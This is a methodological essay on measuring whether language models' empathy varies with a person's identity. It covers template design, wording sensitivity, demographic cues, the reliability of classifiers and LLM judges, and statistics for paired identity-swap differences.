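| Response: explores the speaker's feelings (0 to 2) | 1.56 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Response: expresses warmth or concern (0 to 2) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.60 |

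The response scores come from EPITOME, a trained classifier whose own reliability needs checking.

#### Invariance near chance

With five options, random guessing would score 0.20 on understanding. Over 243 independent guesses, the score would usually fall between 0.15 and 0.25, so none of the four results looks like guessing. But each column is one question asked 243 times with different details, so Llama's 0.35 means it chose the right reply to that question about a third of the time. Zephyr was right about the other story in only two or three of 243 attempts, which suggests a consistent bias toward one or more wrong replies.

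That preference may come from the order of the replies rather than the story. In one multiple-choice test in *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad et al., 2026), GPT-6 Luna chose the first of four options 97% of the time. Formánek and Sotolář don't mention shuffling the replies, and in Jane's template the correct one comes first. Benchmark builders should place the correct reply in each position equally often.

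A model with such low accuracy can hardly fail an invariance test based on accuracy. If Zephyr's 243 answers to the other story came from nine groups of 27, at least six groups would score zero and so look equal. Accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model always picks reply D for a Catholic Jane and reply E for a Muslim Jane. Both score zero, but one Jane is reassured and the other is told she is being silly. The builder should compare which replies the model chose, as well as how many were correct. When accuracy is near or below chance, equal scores show at most that the model misunderstands every group about equally often.

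#### Affect measured against the wrong text

The affect scores use a list that rates words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. Each score is the difference between the reply and the speaker's text. The scores don't use the model's own reading, although Formánek and Sotolář's definition of affective empathy depends on it.

In Jane's case, this could give a higher score to the model that misunderstands her. She is meant to be a happy woman puzzled by her own generosity, and a model that interprets her that way might answer cheerfully. A model that takes her remark about lost integrity at face value might answer gloomily and score better because its reply sounds more like her last message. Formánek and Sotolář themselves consider these measures unreliable because they capture affect only indirectly.

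Inserting attributes may add another error. If the speaker's text includes the filled blanks, and the list rates "lesbian" and "straight" differently, the score will change even when the reply is identical. Scoring the reply only against passages without blanks removes this problem.

#### Two accounts of the group differences

Formánek and Sotolář write in the abstract that they "were unable to find the expected differences" in understanding between social groups. But in the conclusion, they report differences in some intersectional groups, which are defined by more than one attribute.

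The detailed results support the abstract better. Formánek and Sotolář saw no obvious differences between pronouns and named one outlier. When Jane was a lesbian with the pronoun "she", the replies scored 3.36 standard deviations above average for conveying understanding. This score rates the replies and is separate from the multiple-choice test of understanding. Formánek and Sotolář saw nothing unusual in the replies themselves. With several groups and seven scores per model, one extreme value could be due to chance.

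The failure to find differences is also weak evidence of invariance, because one model scored below chance on both templates and there were only two stories.

### How many templates to write

The scores in the table vary widely between the two templates. Llama's score for exploring feelings falls from 1.56 on one to 0.09 on the other, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Formánek and Sotolář report much smaller differences between groups. A model's behavior evidently depends heavily on the situation, and they tested only two.

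More fillings can't make up for this, because every filling of Jane's template is still about a parrot and some pasta. To see why, suppose a builder wants to know how much more envy a model sees in Muslim experiencers than in Catholic ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. The true gap differs from story to story, with a standard deviation of τ, and each identity-swapped pair adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. With T templates and n pairs per template, the standard error of the average gap is

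√( τ²/T + σ²/(T × n) )

Extra fillings shrink only the second term. If τ is 1 point and σ is 2 points, the results are:

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 240 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 0.20 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.14 |

With two templates, using ten times as many fillings barely changes the error, but spreading the original 240 pairs over 40 stories cuts it by nearly three quarters.

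*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) found the same pattern in practice. It measured how often eight models endorsed stereotypes, using 360 templates and 200 statements, then checked how well a sample of 200 responses recovered each model's overall score. The average error was 10.63 percentage points when all 200 responses came from one template, and 1.86 points when they came from random combinations of template and statement. The single template also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the random sample. These templates differed in task, assigned role and tone as well as wording, so an empathy benchmark whose templates all share one format would probably gain less from mixing them.

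Formánek and Sotolář kept the number low to control quality and make translation easier, though they also list it as a limitation. Translation is still difficult in some languages. In Czech, for instance, past-tense verbs change with the subject's gender, so a new pronoun changes words throughout the story.

To get more templates, Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *CALM*, replaced the names in examples from 16 datasets with blanks. This produced 224 templates, from 3 to 319 words long, whereas several earlier bias tests had used 5 to 30, mostly short and similar. When Gupta and colleagues added versions with synonyms and extra clauses or adjectives, the bias scores of five models rose by less than 10%. In an older test, the same kind of changes lowered a score from 41.6 to 13.4.

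But averaging over many templates can hide gaps between social groups. Gupta and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between groups on individual templates, but the groups' averages over all templates were within about three percentage points of each other. A model that overestimates envy for a Muslim woman at a dinner and underestimates it for a Muslim man at a wedding would have an average gap near zero. The builder should publish the gap for each template alongside the average.

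### Small changes in wording

The exact wording of a template can also determine the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took templates from four published bias tests and reworded them by hand, for instance by changing the tense or swapping in synonyms. A small group of language researchers voted on which rewordings to keep. The model tested was RoBERTa, which is far smaller than today's chatbots.

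One of the tests compared how positively the model rated sentences about men and about women. Of 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template. A statistically significant difference in favour of men disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed in one. Some of these changes may be small, since a slight shift can make a barely significant result insignificant.

The same explanation doesn't apply to another test, which measured the percentage of positive traits that the model associated more with men than with women. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the percentage was 22%. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the percentage to 67%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered the percentage to 6%.

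Not all the rewordings kept the meaning. One changed a sentence about how a person feels into one about the kind of situation the person faces. This may matter little for judging whether a sentence is positive, but in an empathy benchmark the model would have to infer a feeling that the original sentence stated.

Recent models are also sensitive to wording, though less so. Gan and colleagues asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether they agreed with each of the 200 statements, using five equivalent questions. In 17.1% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once. Some of these changes would have happened without rewording, so the researchers also sent identical prompts three times. Answers changed in 6.3% of those cases, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, but each model's overall score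 varied by 5 to 14 percentage points with the wording.

Wongso and colleagues repeated the check in November 2026 on two models that choose between labels instead of writing text. They asked each model to rate the intelligence of the residents of 500 places, and measured how closely the ratings followed infant mortality, a proxy for poverty. Given only map coordinates, Jev-1.14 rated people in poorer places as less intelligent under all five versions of the prompt, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.76. GPT-6 Luna's results varied more with the prompt. Given place names, its correlation was −0.62 with the original prompt and −0.01 when the researchers reversed the rating scale. Given only coordinates, its refusal rate rose from 10% to 61% when they reversed the scale.

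GPT-6 Luna's ratings stayed close to 5 out of 10, but under most versions the tiny differences correlated with infant mortality. The model would pass an invariance test that ignores differences of less than half a point. The builder should check whether small differences consistently go in one direction, and count refusals separately for each identity.

### Labels, names and other cues

A template can state an attribute outright or leave the model to infer it. Formánek and Sotolář use labels, such as "a firm [RELIGION]". Labels are clear and easy to swap, but people rarely introduce themselves by listing them.

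In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White and male or female. Three models answered questions about health, salaries and law, and the correct answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 recognised that a user was Black.

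| Cue | Example | Recognised as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Under 2% |

The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. For race, in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. In 32.4% of cases, the direction of the difference found with a single cue would not have matched the direction found with the majority of cues.

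If a model gives Tyrone the same answers as everyone else, it may be unbiased, or it may not have inferred his race at all. Asking the model separately what race it infers only partly distinguishes these cases. OLMo2 never inferred that a user writing in African American dialect was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have been responding to the unusual grammar, in which case speakers of the dialect would still get different advice.

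*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses another kind of cue, a characteristic linked with the group. For example, "Person A prays namaz" implies that the person is Muslim. This sounds more natural than a label, but in an empathy item it also adds an event. If Maya prays before taking her friend to dinner, a reader may reasonably think she is struggling with her feelings and praying for help.

Explicit labels make the best main test for an empathy benchmark because they change the least besides the protected attribute. A second set of items with an indirect cue can then show whether the result holds for the way people usually reveal who they are. Tonneau and colleagues advise reporting results for each cue separately instead of pooling them, which is sensible when the cues can have opposite effects.

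### When filling a blank changes the plot

Even a plain label can alter a story. The table lists some fillings that a builder might try in Jane's template.

| Blank | Possible fillings | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "She" or "he" | The speaker's name is still Jane, so "he" makes the character unusual |
| Education, after a line saying she always wanted to go to university | "A doctoral degree" or "no degree" | One Jane achieved her ambition and the other didn't |
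| "A firm [RELIGION]" | "Catholic" or "atheist" | A small lie about food may weigh more on someone whose faith condemns lying |
| Sexuality together with religion | "Lesbian" and "Catholic" | The pair may suggest a conflict that neither word suggests alone |

The education blank is the clearest fault. A model that finds more sadness in the Jane without a degree may be responding to a disappointed hope, which would be a correct reading of the story. Moving the sentence about university out of the template would fix this. The religion blank is harder to fix because the story depends on Jane's integrity, and rewording the label would not change that. A builder who wants to vary religion would do better with a story in which nobody lies.

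The attribute should also have some reason to be in the text. Jane's context lists her sexuality, religion and education before an anecdote about pasta, and Formánek and Sotolář concede that such background makes the template less natural. Readers generally assume that a writer mentions details because they matter, and a model may also treat them as relevant. Mentioning only one attribute per story, or two when testing their combination, reduces this problem.

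Before testing any model, the builder can give each filled version to different readers and ask them to list what happened and why. If readers of one version mention a disappointment or a moral conflict that readers of the other don't, the inserted attribute has changed the plot.

### The other person in the conversation

The model plays Carl, whose own background may also affect how he sees Jane. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave models a short description of an emotional experience and asked how intense the emotion was. They varied the identity of the experiencer and the identity the model was told to adopt. Models predicted stronger emotions when the two belonged to the same group, and this held for race or ethnicity, nationality and religion.

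A test that compares ratings only by the person's religion can miss a model's bias toward people who share its assigned religion. Suppose a model rates Maya's hurt at 7 when it shares her religion and at 6 when it doesn't. If half of the prompts assign the model a Muslim identity and half a Catholic one, the Muslim and Catholic versions of Maya both average 6.5, and the model appears to treat them alike. The builder should either leave the model's identity out of every prompt or report the matching and non-matching pairs separately.

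#### One at a time or side by side

Templates usually show the model one identity at a time. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares this with prompts that make the model choose between two groups or two statements. Its preference score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On one test about gender stereotypes, the absolute value of Llama-3.1-70B's score was about 0.13 when the model judged the options separately and 0.75 when it had to choose between them. Most models showed a similar shift, which disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the question.

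Maya's feelings are open to interpretation, so a model that passes on separate items might still show a strong preference if asked whether the Muslim or the Catholic Maya is more envious. But a forced choice exaggerates small differences, since a model that would rate one Maya's envy at 5.1 and the other's at 5.0 could choose the first every time. Side-by-side questions are therefore useful for finding the direction of a bias, and separate items for estimating its size. Separate items are also closer to ordinary use, because a chatbot normally responds to one person at a time.

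### Including an unmarked version

The builder needs an unmarked version, with the attribute left out. Comparing a version where Maya is Muslim with one where Maya is Catholic can't show which of the two the model treats differently from a version where Maya's religion isn't stated.

A version that states no protected attribute isn't necessarily neutral, because a model may assume one. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue about race, two of their three models assumed that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". A model may likewise assume a religion for Maya when none is stated. Her name could also suggest a background, so the builder might call her "Person A", as in *ImplicitBBQ*, though this would weaken the story somewhat.

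The unmarked version is also shorter, and its text contains no aside about who Maya is. Adding a version with an irrelevant detail controls for this. Suppose a model rates Maya's envy as follows:

| Version | Envy |
|---|---|
| "Maya" | 4 |
| "Maya, who is left-handed" | 5 |
| "Maya, who is Catholic" | 5 |
| "Maya, who is Muslim" | 6 |

Any aside about Maya seems to raise the model's envy rating by one point, and only "Muslim" seems to raise it by another. Without the version in which Maya is left-handed, the increase would appear to come from religion in both cases.

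This doesn't require a large test. Forty stories in three wordings, each with these four versions and run twice, come to 960 prompts per model, about as many as the 972 per model that JaEm-ST used on its two stories.

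## Rating open-ended replies and checking the raters

When Maya tells a model about her evening, there is no list of options to check its reply against, so a rater has to read and score it. Many builders leave most of the rating to software because even a small invariance test produces hundreds of replies per model. The table compares four kinds of rater.

| Rater | What the score reflects | What it can miss |
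|---|---|---|
| People | How empathic the reply seems to a reader | Faults that only trained readers notice, or that only the recipient would mind |
| Trained classifier | How closely the reply resembles replies that people labelled empathic | Whether the reply suits this particular message |
| Word list | The emotional tone of single words | Negation, sarcasm and whose feelings the words describe |
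| Language model as judge | How well the reply meets written criteria, as the model reads them | Faults that the judge shares with the model it is rating |

### Classifiers and word lists

Formánek and Sotolář scored the replies to Jane with EPITOME, which is both a rating scheme and a classifier trained to apply it. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed it for online peer support. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 on three dimensions. Their examples all answer someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack:

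| Dimension | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: conveying an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about feelings the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

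A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0 on all three. The scheme rewards explicit replies. "You must be devastated" names a feeling, so it looks like a strong interpretation of Maya's evening, but no separate score records whether she is devastated. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the empathy a reply expresses from the empathy its recipient perceives, and EPITOME measures only the first.

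To train the classifier, eight crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of messages and replies after up to an hour of coaching by phone and feedback on practice posts. Their average kappa was 0.69. On the Reddit part of the data, the classifier's accuracy was 79% for emotional reactions, 84% for interpretations and 93% for explorations. The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because 84% of those replies contained no exploration and a program that always output 0 (no exploration) would be right about that often. The classifier also made some mistakes, such as labelling "You are not alone" a strong interpretation.

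Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, found a more serious fault. They inserted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" into replies in 1,000 casual chats and 1,000 technical support conversations, in places where the phrases made no sense. The classifier detected an emotional reaction in 997 of the chats and 992 of the support conversations. The results for explorations were similar. They suggest that benchmarks include items such as the reply "That's terrible, I'm sorry" to someone announcing a promotion. In an invariance test, a model could get similar scores for every identity by opening every reply with the same stock phrases, even if the rest of each reply suited the person badly.

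Word lists, which JaEm-ST used for its affect scores, are simpler still. Typically, a program averages the ratings of the words it finds in a reply. Suppose a list rates "happy" at 0.9 out of 1 for pleasantness and "sad" at 0.1, and contains no other word in these two replies to Maya:

- "You can't have been happy" scores 0.9.
- "You must have been sad" scores 0.1.

The replies mean nearly the same thing, but their scores are far apart. Word lists do give the same text the same score every time, so they can help a builder notice that a model's vocabulary changes with identity, but they can't show which vocabulary is better.

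Other automatic measures of tone can be misleading too. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing warmth score that, like word lists, relies on style. Given two replies to the same question, the score matched human raters' choice of the more empathic one only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4o matched their choice 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%, but both were less reliable when the replies differed only subtly, as replies to an identity-swapped pair often will.

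### How well raters agree with experts

A builder who uses a language model as a judge gives it the conversation, the reply and a description of each point on the scale, and asks for a score, often with a reason. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several known faults of such judges, including a bias toward longer answers and a tendency to mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. Both faults could matter a great deal when rating empathy.

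Builders usually check a judge against people. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.72 with the average human rating. But people also disagree with one another. Clinicians who rated empathy in *Can AI Relate* (2024) reached kappas of only 0.25 to 0.42, so it is hard to say how closely a judge should match any of them.

#### Kumar and colleagues' comparison

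The most thorough study of this question is by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They took 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework, a set of questions about the reply:

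- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, including one about empathy as a whole.
- EPITOME has its three dimensions.
- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, such as how far the reply would make the person feel understood.
- Lend an Ear has six, such as how far the supporter gave unwanted advice.

Three communication experts independently answered all 21 questions, producing 3,150 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same. The researchers also had 2,844 ratings from crowdworkers. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The three models performed similarly, so the main results use only Gemini.

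| Comparison | Lowest kappa | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemini with the experts' median rating | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Crowd with the experts' median rating | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The crowd's figures come from the results for each question because the paper's text gives slightly different ones. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

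How well the experts agreed depended on what they had to judge:

| Question | Between experts (median) | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did it explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
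| Did it paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Did it communicate an understanding of the person? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts can see whether a reply gives advice or asks questions, so they can agree about this without knowing much about the person's state of mind. Judging whether a reply shows understanding takes more interpretation, and experts agree much less, although they agreed fairly well (0.60) on whether a reply would make someone feel understood. The low agreement is a problem for an empathy benchmark because understanding is what its builder most wants to measure. The builder can get more reliable ratings by asking about visible behaviours, but a model could then score well by asking many questions without understanding the answers.

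#### Expert agreement as a yardstick

Researchers often treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and calculate a judge's F1 against it. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is misleading for subjective ratings. A score one point away from the experts' median counts as wrong, and F1 tends to be lower on longer scales. Even the experts averaged an F1 of 0.64 on EPITOME's three-point scale and only 0.32 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, although their kappas were higher on Perceived Empathy.

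They propose comparing a judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. If experts reach 0.76 on a question, a judge that reaches 0.40 is doing badly. If experts reach only 0.29, the question probably needs rewriting before anyone relies on a judge's answers to it. This is clearly better than a fixed target such as "kappa above 0.6", which would reject good judges on hard questions and accept mediocre ones on easy questions.

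The comparison favours the model somewhat. The median of three experts' ratings is less noisy than any one expert's, so a judge can agree with the median better than the experts agree with one another, even if it rates no better than they do. Gemini's prompt also included three examples with the experts' scores. A fairer test would measure how well the judge and a fourth expert each agree with the same panel. Gemini also had an important failure that the medians don't show. On dismissing emotions, it agreed with the experts far less than they agreed with one another, so a builder who relied on it could miss some of the most hurtful replies.

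### Agreement is not correctness

Experts can agree because they learned the same theory. All three experts in this study co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six questions where a comparison was possible, their ratings agreed more with those of the untrained crowd (median kappa 0.33) than with those of the experts (median kappa 0.11).

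Kumar and colleagues suggest that the support-seekers and the crowd may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. This is plausible, because weighted kappa falls when one group rates everything higher than another. A builder can remove this effect by comparing correlations instead. If the crowd still matches the support-seekers better than the experts do, the experts are probably applying standards that the support-seekers don't share.

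But recipients and ordinary readers can also overlook problems. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had 94 adults in the United States rate replies that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to people in distress. Among other things, the readers looked for endorsement, such as agreeing with someone's claim that a friend had wronged them. By majority vote, they caught only 18 of the 30 cases that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, although the friend's replies contained more endorsement.

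The two judges in that study, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed more closely with the clinically trained raters, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 against their average. The judges agreed with each other even more, at 0.75 to 0.78. They may be more consistent than people, but Chi and colleagues warn that such judges may also share blind spots. The clinically trained raters reached a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement, so their verdicts aren't a reliable standard for it either.

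In an invariance test, recipients and experts are suited to judging different things. Maya is the best judge of whether a reply made her feel understood, but a clinician may be better at noticing that the model encouraged her to resent her friend. If the model does this more often when Maya is Muslim, ratings of warmth alone might not show the difference.

### When the rater sees the protected attribute

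A rater who knows that Maya is Muslim may score a reply differently for that reason alone. The builder may then blame the model that wrote the reply, or fail to see that its replies really were worse. In this invented example, a judge scores the same replies from 1 to 5 under three conditions:

| Replies | Judge sees "Catholic" | Judge sees "Muslim" | Religion masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to Catholic Maya | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
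| Written to Muslim Maya | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The replies to the Muslim Maya are 0.4 points worse in every column, but the judge adds 0.4 points whenever the word "Muslim" appears. An ordinary test shows the judge each reply with its original prompt, so both groups of replies average 4.0 and the model appears to treat the two women alike. If the replies had been equally good, the same judge would have scored those to the Muslim Maya 0.4 points higher.

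Each row keeps the replies fixed, so a change between its first two columns comes from the judge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) similarly defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between the scores of inputs that differ only in irrelevant surface attributes. But religion is sometimes relevant. A suggestion to unwind with a glass of wine may suit one Maya better than the other, so a builder should run this test on replies that would suit both.

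*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) checks whether identity affected a judge's score by asking the judge. Its rubric has the judge imagine the same prompt with the attribute swapped and report whether its assessment would change. This is easy to do, but it depends on the judge correctly identifying what influences its scores.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often don't report such influences. It had six models choose the better of two texts with invented labels describing the writers, then swapped the labels. On creative writing, education labels shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points, but its explanations mentioned education only 13% of the time. Age labels also shifted choices, and on creative writing no judge mentioned age. Gender labels had little effect, at most 6 points. The labels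 described the writer of a text, whereas Maya is the recipient, and newer judges may behave differently. Even so, a builder should swap the attribute and compare the scores instead of relying on the judge's explanation.

#### An age effect with only one judge

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much ratings can depend on the choice of judge. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis, using 156 prompts that varied the patient's age, gender, education, geographical group and illness. Both models then rated all the speeches from 1 to 3 for cognitive empathy and for affective empathy (how far a speech shared and validated the patient's feelings).

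With GPT-4o as the judge, speeches to children and older adults scored about 2.8 to 3.0 for affective empathy, while those to middle-aged patients scored about 2.1 to 2.6. With Claude as the judge, age had no statistically significant effect. The correlation between the two judges' scores was below 0.5, and GPT-4o's scores were about 0.3 points higher on average.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the age bias is specific to GPT-4o's evaluation. That may be right, but their design can't establish it. Both judges were always given the original prompt, including the patient's age, so GPT-4o may have reacted to the age itself or detected a real difference in warmth that Claude missed. Age was also tied to diagnosis. For example, all the children had obesity, and all the Alzheimer's patients were 70 or older. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore be due to the diagnosis.

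Cognitive empathy appeared stable across all groups, but the averages were about 2.8 to 3.0 on a scale that ends at 3, so no group had much room to score higher. Scores this close to the maximum also make judges hard to check. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a judge and human raters gave identical scores to 87% of one system's dialogues, but their weighted kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the human ratings were high. If most scores are near the maximum, a builder needs a more demanding scale before concluding that a model treats groups equally.

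Four members of Yao and colleagues' team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches. They scored speeches addressed to African women lower for affective empathy than those addressed to European women (p = 0.029), a difference that neither judge detected. However, the comparison used only ten speeches per group, and the human raters saw the prompts too, so their expectations may have influenced the scores.

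### A procedure for checking raters

The builder can start by having the judge rate 100 replies twice each, once with the Catholic prompt and once with the Muslim prompt. The replies should suit either version of Maya and not mention her religion. The two ratings should come from separate conversations, because a judge given both prompts together could even out its scores. If the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their average has a standard error of 0.05, so the test should usually detect a consistent bias of 0.15 points.

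The same check works for classifiers. EPITOME's classifier gave unusually high scores to the replies to a lesbian Jane, but it takes both the message and the reply as input, so Jane's description may have raised the scores. Scoring the same replies again with other versions of Jane would show whether it did.

Next, the judge rates the model's actual replies with the attribute visible and again with it masked. Masking means removing the attribute from the prompt and replacing any words in the reply that reveal it. Some replies, such as one that suggests talking to an imam, stop making sense when masked. The builder should count these separately for each identity, because a model that brings up religion with only one Maya is already treating the two differently. If a gap in ratings appears only when the attribute is visible, the judge may have created it or may be responding to how well the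 replies suit each identity. The results for identical replies help distinguish these explanations.

At least two judges should do all of this, preferably from different developers and unrelated to the model under test. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated its own speeches as more empathic than people did. The builder should look at each judge's results before averaging them, since an average would have made it look as if both judges in that study had found a moderate age effect.

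People then check a sample of the replies. The sample should include a random selection, to show how reliable the judges are overall, and extra cases where the judges disagreed or masking changed the score. Experts can look for faults that ordinary readers often miss, such as dismissal and endorsement. People from the groups concerned can say how a reply would come across to them, which the experts may not know.

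Shi and colleagues found that people differ widely in the absolute scores they give but tend to agree on which of several replies to the same question is more empathic. The builder can therefore show each person the two replies to an identity-swapped pair, masked and in random order, and ask whether they would rather receive one or see no difference. If both Muslim and Catholic readers usually prefer the reply the model wrote to the Catholic Maya, the model has probably served the Muslim Maya worse, even if every judge gave the two replies the same score.

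## Measuring whether answers change with identity

Suppose a model rates Maya's envy at 44 out of 100 when she is Catholic and at 48 when she is Muslim. Her religion may have caused the difference, but the model might have given different ratings for two copies of the same text. Even if religion did cause it, the effect may be limited to stories about promotions or too small to matter.

### Paired differences

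Language models choose their words partly at random, so a benchmark builder has to run each version of a story several times, in separate conversations. Many studies set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 and run each prompt once, but that doesn't guarantee stable answers. Hou and colleagues used a temperature of 0 but had to repeat part of their experiment because one model answered with strings of exclamation marks.

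For each story, the builder then averages the runs of each version and subtracts one average from the other. Pairing helps because stories usually differ from each other far more than the two versions of one story do. Suppose envy ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across stories, and the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 4. With 40 stories, the average difference has a standard error of 0.6 points if every story appears in both versions, and 4.5 points if each version has its own 40 stories.

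In this invented example, a model rated four stories five times in each version:

| Story | Catholic | Muslim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's promotion | 44 | 48 | 4 |
| A sister's wedding | 61 | 58 | −3 |
| A classmate's prize | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| A neighbour's new house | 52 | 50 | −2 |

The signed mean, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is (4 − 3 + 5 − 2) / 4 = 1. The mean absolute difference, which ignores them, is (4 + 3 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 3.5. Someone who saw only the signed mean would think that religion barely affects this model, although its ratings change by 3.5 points on average. The builder needs both figures because the signed mean shows whether the model attributes more envy to one group overall, while the mean absolute difference shows how much religion changes its ratings of individual stories.

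The mean absolute difference can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose the model's ratings of an identical text vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/5) = 1.26, and its absolute value is 1.0 on average. The observed 3.5 is well above that, so the model is responding to something in the text. If the standard deviation between runs were 7 points, random variation alone would produce about 3.5, and the table would not be evidence of an effect.

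The signed mean is much less certain. The four differences have a standard deviation of 4.1, so the 95% confidence interval for the average over stories of this kind runs from −5.5 to 7.5. Four stories are too few to show whether the model tends to attribute more envy to Muslims.

Researchers often convert such averages to standardised units, which can mislead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swaps details such as gender in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. With 100 respondents, rerun noise alone gave a score of about 0.09. But a model that shifts every respondent by nearly the same small amount gets a very large score, because the differences hardly vary. This would happen if every Muslim character's envy rose by between 0.4 and 0.6 points out of 100, which is a trivial effect. The study therefore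 also compares each shift with the spread of answers among real people. For an empathy benchmark, the simplest remedy is to publish the difference in the original points.

### Changes that any rewording would cause

An identity swap also changes the wording, so a builder needs a baseline for the effect of rewording as well as for variation between reruns. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses rewordings that preserve meaning as its baseline for judging a difference.

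*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess emergency patients, includes a control of this kind. Its main test changes a patient's gender and first name together. Separate runs change only the gender, or replace the name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If replacing the name affects the answers as much as changing the gender does, the builder can't attribute the effect to gender. For Maya's religion, a similar control would replace "Catholic" with "Roman Catholic".

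Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity or Prompt Noise?* how much a noise baseline can change a conclusion. They had seven models write over 30 million short programs while playing people of different genders, countries and occupations, none of which should affect the code. For each model and set of tasks, they measured how much the average score varied between identities. They then shuffled the scores among identities within each task 1,000 times to see how much the averages would vary if identity made no difference.

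Country had the largest raw spread in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task set. But each country had fewer programs than each occupation, so the country averages were noisier. When compared with the shuffled data, country had a median ratio of 1.00, which is what chance would produce. Occupation had a ratio of 1.29, a real but tiny effect. The occupations with the best scores also differed from model to model, so none was consistently favoured. Gender had a ratio of 1.35, but Eren and colleagues could not separate its effect from the wording of the prompts. They ran each prompt only once and recommend that future tests combine every identity with several wordings and run each prompt repeatedly.

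Their correction for noise also works for the four stories about envy. They square the observed spread, subtract the square of the spread expected by chance, and take the square root. The root-mean-square difference between the Catholic and Muslim versions is 3.67 and the rerun noise is 1.26, so the corrected difference is √(3.67² − 1.26²), or about 3.4 points.

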